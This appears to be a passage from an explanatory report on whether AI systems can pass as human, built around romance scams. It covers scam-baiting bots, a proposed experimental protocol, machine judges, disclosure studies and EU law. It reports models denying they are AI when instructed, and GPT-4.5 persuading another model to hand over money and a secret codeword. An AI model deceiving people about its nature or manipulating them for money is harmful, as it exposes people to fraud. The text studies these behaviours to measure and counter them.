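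In one conversation with a pilot version, a scammer posing as a Ukrainian beautician befriended its persona "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer. After five days the scammer asked to switch to another messaging app. The two then chatted daily about meals and exercise until the scammer shared a magazine article about bitcoin and, on the twelfth day, asked Jason to install a trading app. Jason stalled until the researchers ended the conversation after 28 days. By then the scammer was writing, "I'm very worried about you".

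Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the characters, and Chatterbox talked with 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days. The longest had 487 messages over 46 days.

In most of these conversations, scammers asked questions that tested whether the victim was genuine. One said "there are a lot of fake people here" and asked whether the character was real. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20 per cent of conversations. On WhatsApp, where the system could send pictures, it met 84 per cent of these requests.

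Spokoyny and colleagues do not report how often scammers caught on. This would be hard to measure, because a scammer who stops writing may have recognised a machine or just lost interest. They also left out conversations of fewer than ten turns, which excludes any scammer who noticed at once, although many of the shortest conversations ended early for technical reasons. In initial trials with OpenAI's models and Llama 3, some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers then switched to newer open models, which wrote more naturally.

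A long conversation is also weak evidence that the scammer believed the victim was real. Suppose another week of messages costs a scammer $20 in labour, and a real target brings in $200 on average. Continuing is then profitable on average if the chance that the target is real is above 10 per cent, so a scammer who was 85 per cent sure that Jason was fake should still have kept writing to him. Because a wasted week costs so little, scammers have reason to tolerate far more doubt than someone about to send $2,000 should.

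A scammer who reveals a payment account takes a greater risk, because investigators can trace it or have it closed. Scammers did this much less often, giving a cryptocurrency address in 2.9 per cent of conversations and a Cash App payment account in 3.7 per cent. Each figure rose to 7.7 per cent among conversations that moved to WhatsApp. Scammers who revealed such details typically did so after 70 or more messages. They probably believed the victim was real, but the others may have been suspicious, given up or not reached that stage.

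Nigerian scammers use the word "alaye" to identify fellow fraudsters and avoid wasting time on them. When one tried it on the model, the model asked what the word meant, as a real victim would. An experienced deceiver can watch for one kind of deception and overlook another, as Cicero's opponents did in Diplomacy.

Chatterbox also had help from people in passing as human. Reviewers approved every selfie, every move to another app and the first ten exchanges with each scammer. After those exchanges, a reviewer had to check the conversation each time the scammer sent ten more messages. Reviewers could choose between several replies or write their own. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a similar system, in which ChatGPT suggests replies to real scammers and people can step in. It also describes "Lenny", an older program that stalled phone scammers by playing the same recorded clips over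 and over. If recordings can do this, a machine does not need to be able to pass a Turing test to waste a scammer's time.

The researchers spent about $2 a day on the language models in Chatterbox, not counting the human reviewers' time. At that price, the fees that insiders described as the main barrier to automating romance scams look small, even compared with the cost of forced labour. But the researchers used Chinese models, which the syndicates told their workers to avoid for fear of government surveillance.

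## How to test whether an AI system can pass as human in practice

A test of whether a machine can pass as human in practice has to count every attempt, give people something to lose, and include some people who haven't been warned that they might be talking to a machine. Fraud records show what victims lost, but they don't show how many attempts failed. Researchers can count every attempt in a laboratory test, but the participants usually have almost nothing at risk.

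### What a claim of passing must specify

A claim that a model passes as human is incomplete unless it includes who the model fooled, what warning they had, what they stood to lose from a mistake, and how long and through what channel they talked. It also needs the results of real people in the same role, the outside checks that participants could make, and the model's instructions. The instructions matter because adding a persona was enough to turn GPT-4.5 from a clear failure into a clear pass.

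| | Jones and Bergen | Gressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students and paid volunteers | 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community |
| Warning | One of two witnesses is a machine | None |
| Cost of a mistake | None | Installing a free app |
| Time and channel | 5 or 15 minutes of text | Seven days of text |
| Human comparison | Uncoached participants | Staff with six hours of training |
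| Outside checks | None | None |

Neither study compared the machine with a competent swindler. A machine that succeeds less often than a swindler can still do more harm. If it succeeds half as often but approaches ten times as many people, it collects five times as many payments.

### Why verdicts and payments both matter

Researchers need to record whether each person believed the machine was human and whether that same person paid, because totals alone don't show whether the payers were fooled. Suppose 100 people chat with a machine that then asks them for money. Sixty believe it is human, 40 suspect it is a machine, and 40 pay. If every payer believed it was human, exposing the machine might have stopped them all from paying. But the totals would be the same if every payer had suspected a machine and paid anyway, in which case exposing it might have made no difference.

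Some people will never have wondered whether their partner was human. If researchers only ask "human or machine?", these people will probably answer "human", and researchers won't be able to distinguish them from people who weighed the evidence. Researchers should first ask an open question, such as "what was your partner like?", and count how many people mention AI without prompting.

The transcript alone is a poor guide to suspicion, because a target who has doubts may never type "are you a bot?" For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, 784 people in 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and gave the next thing they would say to find out whether the partner was an AI. People asked directly in only 31 per cent of replies. Another 37 per cent of replies contained no explicit test, partly because some people misread the task and partly because others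 would have checked the context or ended the conversation. In dating scenarios, people asked directly less often and more often requested something like a video call, probably because the direct question could offend a real match.

### A protocol with eight groups

In one design, each participant receives a sum of money and texts one partner for a week. Every partner, human or language model, plays the same invented character and follows the same plan. On the last day, the partner asks the participant to send the whole sum for a joint purchase. Participants who send it to a human get double back, those who send it to a machine get nothing, and those who refuse keep what they have. The researchers set these payouts and don't tell the human partners about them, so the human partners have nothing to hide about the payouts.

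Three choices, each made at random, produce the eight groups:

- The partner is a human or a machine.
- The sum is $1 or $50.
- The participant reads either that half of the partners are AI systems that will keep the money, or only that half of the partners will keep the money.

Both versions of the instructions give the same odds of losing and differ only in whether they mention machines. "Unwarned" participants are therefore not warned about machines, just as Cicero's opponents were not. Most targets of fraud have no warning of any kind, so a further pair of groups could read instructions that don't mention partners who keep the money.

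The possible gain and loss grow in proportion, so the cost rule gives the same best threshold at $50 as at $1. If people refuse more often at $50, they are reacting to the size of the sum. Part of that reaction may be ordinary risk aversion, which a lottery with the same payouts but no partner could measure.

The order of the questions matters because each one gives participants a hint about what is being tested. Researchers should first record the decision about the money, then ask for the open description, and then ask how likely the partner was to be an AI. Finally, they should reveal that half of the partners were machines and ask for a final verdict. Each participant has one partner, so nobody can identify the machine by comparing two, as the volunteers in the study by Gressel and colleagues could.

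After a participant makes a provisional decision, but before any money moves, the researchers offer an outside check. For 5 per cent of the sum, they will reveal whether this partner will return the money, and the participant can then reconsider. For someone who has learned nothing useful from the conversation, the check is worth ten times its price. The share of participants who decline it would show how much people undervalue checking.

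Each group needs roughly 200 people, or 1,600 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.5 in d′ between the $1 and $50 groups among unwarned people. The sums at stake would cost about $41,000 if participants did no better than chance. The human partners would cost more, because 800 week-long friendships at 15 minutes a day take 1,400 hours of chat. A first study might therefore use shorter conversations.

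People may be careless with money they were given, so participants could earn the $50 through a dull task before the chats begin. After the last question, the researchers would explain everything and give $50 to anyone who had lost it. Promising this refund in advance would remove the stakes, and news of it would spread, so all participants should finish at about the same time. As in earlier studies of unwarned people, participants would need to consent to deception beforehand.

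### What each result would mean

Researchers can calculate d′ from the shares of machines and humans that people refused. The threshold comes from the second share alone:

threshold = −z(share of humans refused)

This is how far above the average human's score a partner must be, in standard deviations, before people refuse. In these invented results, the $50 group could have changed in two ways:

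| Group | Machines refused | Humans refused | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| $50, people more suspicious | 60% | 48% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| $50, people better at judging | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.84 |

In both cases, people stop twice as many machines when the stakes are raised. In the first case, they do so by also turning away almost half of the real humans. Researchers could not tell the two cases apart in a study without human partners.

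Several explanations of how people respond to stakes and warnings would then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| High stakes make people better judges | d′ rises with the sum, with and without a warning |
| High stakes only make people suspicious | People refuse more humans and more machines, and d′ stays the same |
| People don't consider machines until someone mentions them | The sum raises d′ only in the warned groups |
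| People could use the clues but don't think to | d′ is near zero for unwarned payments but high for final verdicts |
| The imitation leaves people nothing they can use | d′ is near zero for payments and verdicts in every group |

The last explanation needs the most care, because a small study can easily miss a difference when one exists. Even with 200 people per group, a measured d′ of zero would have a margin of error of at least ±0.25. Researchers should report the largest d′ that fits the data instead of declaring the machine indistinguishable.

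Some people refuse every request for money, whether it comes from a human or a machine. This affects the threshold for paying, so researchers should calculate a separate threshold for the verdicts. Neither threshold will apply to a dating site where one contact in 100 is a machine. The d′ is more likely to apply there, provided the people and the conversations are similar.

### Simulated victims

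Using a language model as the victim costs far less than using 1,600 people. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, GPT-4.5 tried to persuade GPT-4o to donate virtual money. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, it did far better than OpenAI's other available models because it tended to ask for modest sums. In a related test, it was the best at getting GPT-4o to reveal a secret codeword, ten percentage points ahead of the smaller reasoning model o3-mini.

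Asking for small sums is a sensible tactic against people too. If turning away a genuine person would feel as bad as losing $5, someone asked for $5 should refuse only when the chance of fraud is above 50 per cent, but someone asked for $100 should refuse when it is above about 5 per cent. Small requests therefore score better on a test that counts successes, while a fraudster cares about the total money obtained. Simulations should report both the number of successful requests and the total.

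GPT-4o had no money or friendship at stake, and its payment does not show that it identified its partner as human. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models, so OpenAI apparently did not treat the score as a prediction of fraud. The result also provides little evidence about current models or people.

Simulated victims could still help researchers choose which personas and requests to try on real participants. To check this, researchers could run the same 20 pitches on both. If the pitches that got the most money from simulated victims also got the most from people, the simulation would be a fair guide to which pitch is most dangerous, even if its percentages were wrong.

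### Machine judges

A machine can also replace the judge. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked programs to pick the one with the human witness. The best was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, which was right 89 per cent of the time. Language models that read the conversations came next:

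| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona that fooled people also fooled the language models, though they still scored above chance. It made little difference to GPTZero, but GPTZero recognised the rule-based ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while both language models recognised it every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects AI in general. Using a statistical method does not guarantee success either, as the open-source detector DetectGPT scored 46 per cent.

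These scores confirm that the conversations contained usable clues, but not how many people a machine would fool. In the protocol above, machine judges would be most useful after the participants had finished. If people's d′ was near zero but a program could still tell the transcripts apart, better training or software might help. If the program failed too, outside checks would look more promising.

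The 89 per cent is also higher than a dating site could expect, because GPTZero could compare two conversations. When it labelled them one at a time, as a dating site would have to, it was right 77 per cent of the time. If it misjudged people and machines at the same rate on a site where one account in 100 was a machine, 29 of every 30 accounts it flagged would belong to people.

Detection may be harder in a real friendship. Hager and colleagues point out that the human judges often asked questions designed to expose a machine, so the transcripts may contain more clues than an unsuspecting conversation would. The best programs were also newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' writing.

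### A Turing test for any pair of agents

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, extend the imitation game to anything that can exchange messages. In their basic version, a judge of type B talks either to another B or to an A that is imitating a B, with equal probability. A passes if:

probability that the judge is right ≤ ½ + ε

Here ε is a small margin that the tester sets in advance. A more general version lets the judge be a third kind of agent. In the gardening case, the target of imitation is a human friend, the imitator is a language model, and the judge is the sort of person a fraudster would approach. The definition requires the tester to state who the judge is, which people often leave out when they claim that a system passes as human.

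The Turing test has the same weakness as other tests that report only the share of right answers. If half the witnesses are human, a judge who calls every witness human is right exactly half the time, so every machine passes, including ELIZA. That result correctly predicts how this judge will respond to the machine, but it isn't evidence that the machine imitates a person well. Reporting d′, which measures how well the judge tells humans from machines, separately from the judge's threshold for answering "human" would solve this.

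In another version of the test, the imitator can question a specimen of its target beforehand. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that this access can determine whether the imitator passes, using an agent that asks for a password known only to its own kind. The imitator passes perfectly if it can ask a specimen for the password, and fails otherwise. Similarly, a family code word stops a caller who has only cloned a son's voice, but not one who has already tricked the son into revealing the word.

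They also study whether testers can skip comparing a new model with a person if a judge can't tell the new model from an old one, or the old one from a person. Under one of their theorems, testers can do this, with a larger margin, if the same judge nearly always questions the partner in the same way in both tests. With a margin of 0.05 in each test and the same questioning 99 per cent of the time, the judge would correctly tell the new model from a person at most about 61 per cent of the time. This could save money when companies release models faster than anyone can recruit participants. But people looking for a particular chatbot probably ask different questions from people looking for a human, and the theorem doesn't justify replacing a human judge with a machine.

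Mitropolsky and colleagues tried their tests on nine language models, which judged and imitated one another. The scores broadly matched the models' standing on ordinary benchmarks. As judges, the models asked more questions about science and logic than humans usually do. The experiments had no human judges, so they support using the tests to compare models but leave open how well the tests would predict whether a model can deceive people.

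### Ability and willingness

A model that answers "I'm an AI" fails every Turing test, however well it could imitate a person. Testers who want to measure ability therefore have to tell it to pass as human. Whether it admits to being an AI under various instructions is a separate question about its willingness to deceive.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being AI when given the instructions from their WhatsApp experiment. They asked each model five questions 20 times each, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to a complaint that it is unethical to deceive people with AI. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. The instructions told the models to stay in character and hide that they were AI, so the result shows that they followed an operator's instructions, not that they tend to pose as human without them.

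Two later studies varied the instructions. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in text. *RealityTest* tested 17 text models and six speech models, then examined the three best of each type more closely, using questions that people had written or spoken in five languages.

| Instructions | Gausen and colleagues: share of answers admitting to be AI | *RealityTest*, best models |
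|---|---|---|
| No role, or "helpful assistant" | Nearly 100% for most models | 75–91% |
| A role or persona | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| Never admit to being AI | Under 1.5% | 3–27% |

The text models in *RealityTest* disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time when they were given a role to play but no instruction to hide anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, GPT-5.1 disclosed 86 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 13 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, was among the most candid models without a role, at close to 90 per cent, but a single sentence telling it to hide its identity brought its rate below 5 per cent. Some newer models are therefore more candid by default, but instructions can still stop them from disclosing almost as easily as before.

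The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a test with a few standard questions can mislead. Instructions can also make models more likely to disclose that they are AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), adding the line "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate at which models playing professionals admitted to being AI from 23 to 67 per cent. With a general instruction to be honest, the rate was only 26 per cent. But when Gausen and colleagues put a similar line before instructions to hide being an AI, the models still admitted it less than a quarter of the time.

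An online friend who answers yes to "are you an AI?" is almost certainly a machine, but a no is only weak evidence that the friend is human. Suppose real people never say yes and a fraudster's model says yes between 3 and 27 per cent of the time, the range in *RealityTest*. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the friend is a machine should lower that estimate only to between 42 and 49 per cent after any answer other than yes.

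Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train models to admit they are AI whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever the operator's instructions. A trained habit would be harder for a fraudster to remove than a label on a website, and disclosure would interrupt people who enjoy role-play only if they asked. Gausen and colleagues considered a universal phrase, such as "AI alert", that every model would have to answer truthfully, but rejected it partly because attackers would know which phrase to train against. They accept that disclosure on request cannot directly help people who never think to ask.

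### Disclosure law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets this requirement. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. AI companions and systems that give financial advice will probably need to repeat the notice. Agents that make bookings or negotiate must disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent.

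Providers need not give notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine, or if the law authorises the system for investigating crime. The Commission limits the first exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

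The duty to disclose has two limits that matter for fraud. It covers only direct interaction, so it does not apply when a person reviews an AI draft and sends it as their own message, which is how the scam compounds mostly used ChatGPT. Article 50 also applies to finished systems and does not explicitly cover the general-purpose models underneath them. The European Commission encourages the makers of these models to build in disclosure, but a fraudster who turns one into a fake friend would apparently be the provider with the duty to disclose, and is unlikely to comply. The law should work better against companies that want their sales bots to pass as human, because regulators can find and fine them.

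California's BOT Act has required disclosure since July 2019. Gausen and colleagues observed in March 2026 that neither it nor the EU's AI Act gave much guidance on what reliable disclosure looks like in live conversation. The European Commission's guidelines have since partly filled that gap for Europe.

The AI Act allows for experiments like the one proposed here because it excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. Research ethics and data protection law still apply, and the exclusion ends if anyone also uses the system for another purpose.

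### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, ideally without revealing which one. Unlike human judgment, it works equally well however convincingly a bot imitates a person. A platform could also check every new account, which would protect people who never think to ask whether they are talking to a bot.

The European Commission suggests a related scheme in which AI agents carry credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets, so that people can verify what an agent is and what it may do. This suits honest operators, but a fraudster's agent would carry no credential, and people tend to treat an unlabelled partner as human. If people carried the credentials instead, an account without one would attract suspicion.

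That would be hard on honest people who have no suitable documents or need to stay anonymous, such as abuse survivors on a forum. If there were many such people, users would learn to ignore a missing credential, and credentials would lose most of their usefulness.

A larger problem is that someone can verify an account and then hand it to a language model, because the credential is tied to the account and not to the messages. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds already set up profiles with purchased identities costing $70 to $100, and a division with 300 workers has 300 people who could pass a check in person. Limiting each person to one account would still make automation harder, since a model that could otherwise run 10,000 profiles would need 10,000 people willing or forced to lend their names. Repeating the check at random, or just before a payment, would make lending harder.

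Even a perfect credential would only rule out machines. The trafficked worker who writes to a victim every day is human, and a credential confirming this might make the victim trust him more. When someone asks for money, checking their identity or their story is more useful than checking that they are human. The woman could ask for the name of the hospital, find its number herself and offer to pay the bill directly.
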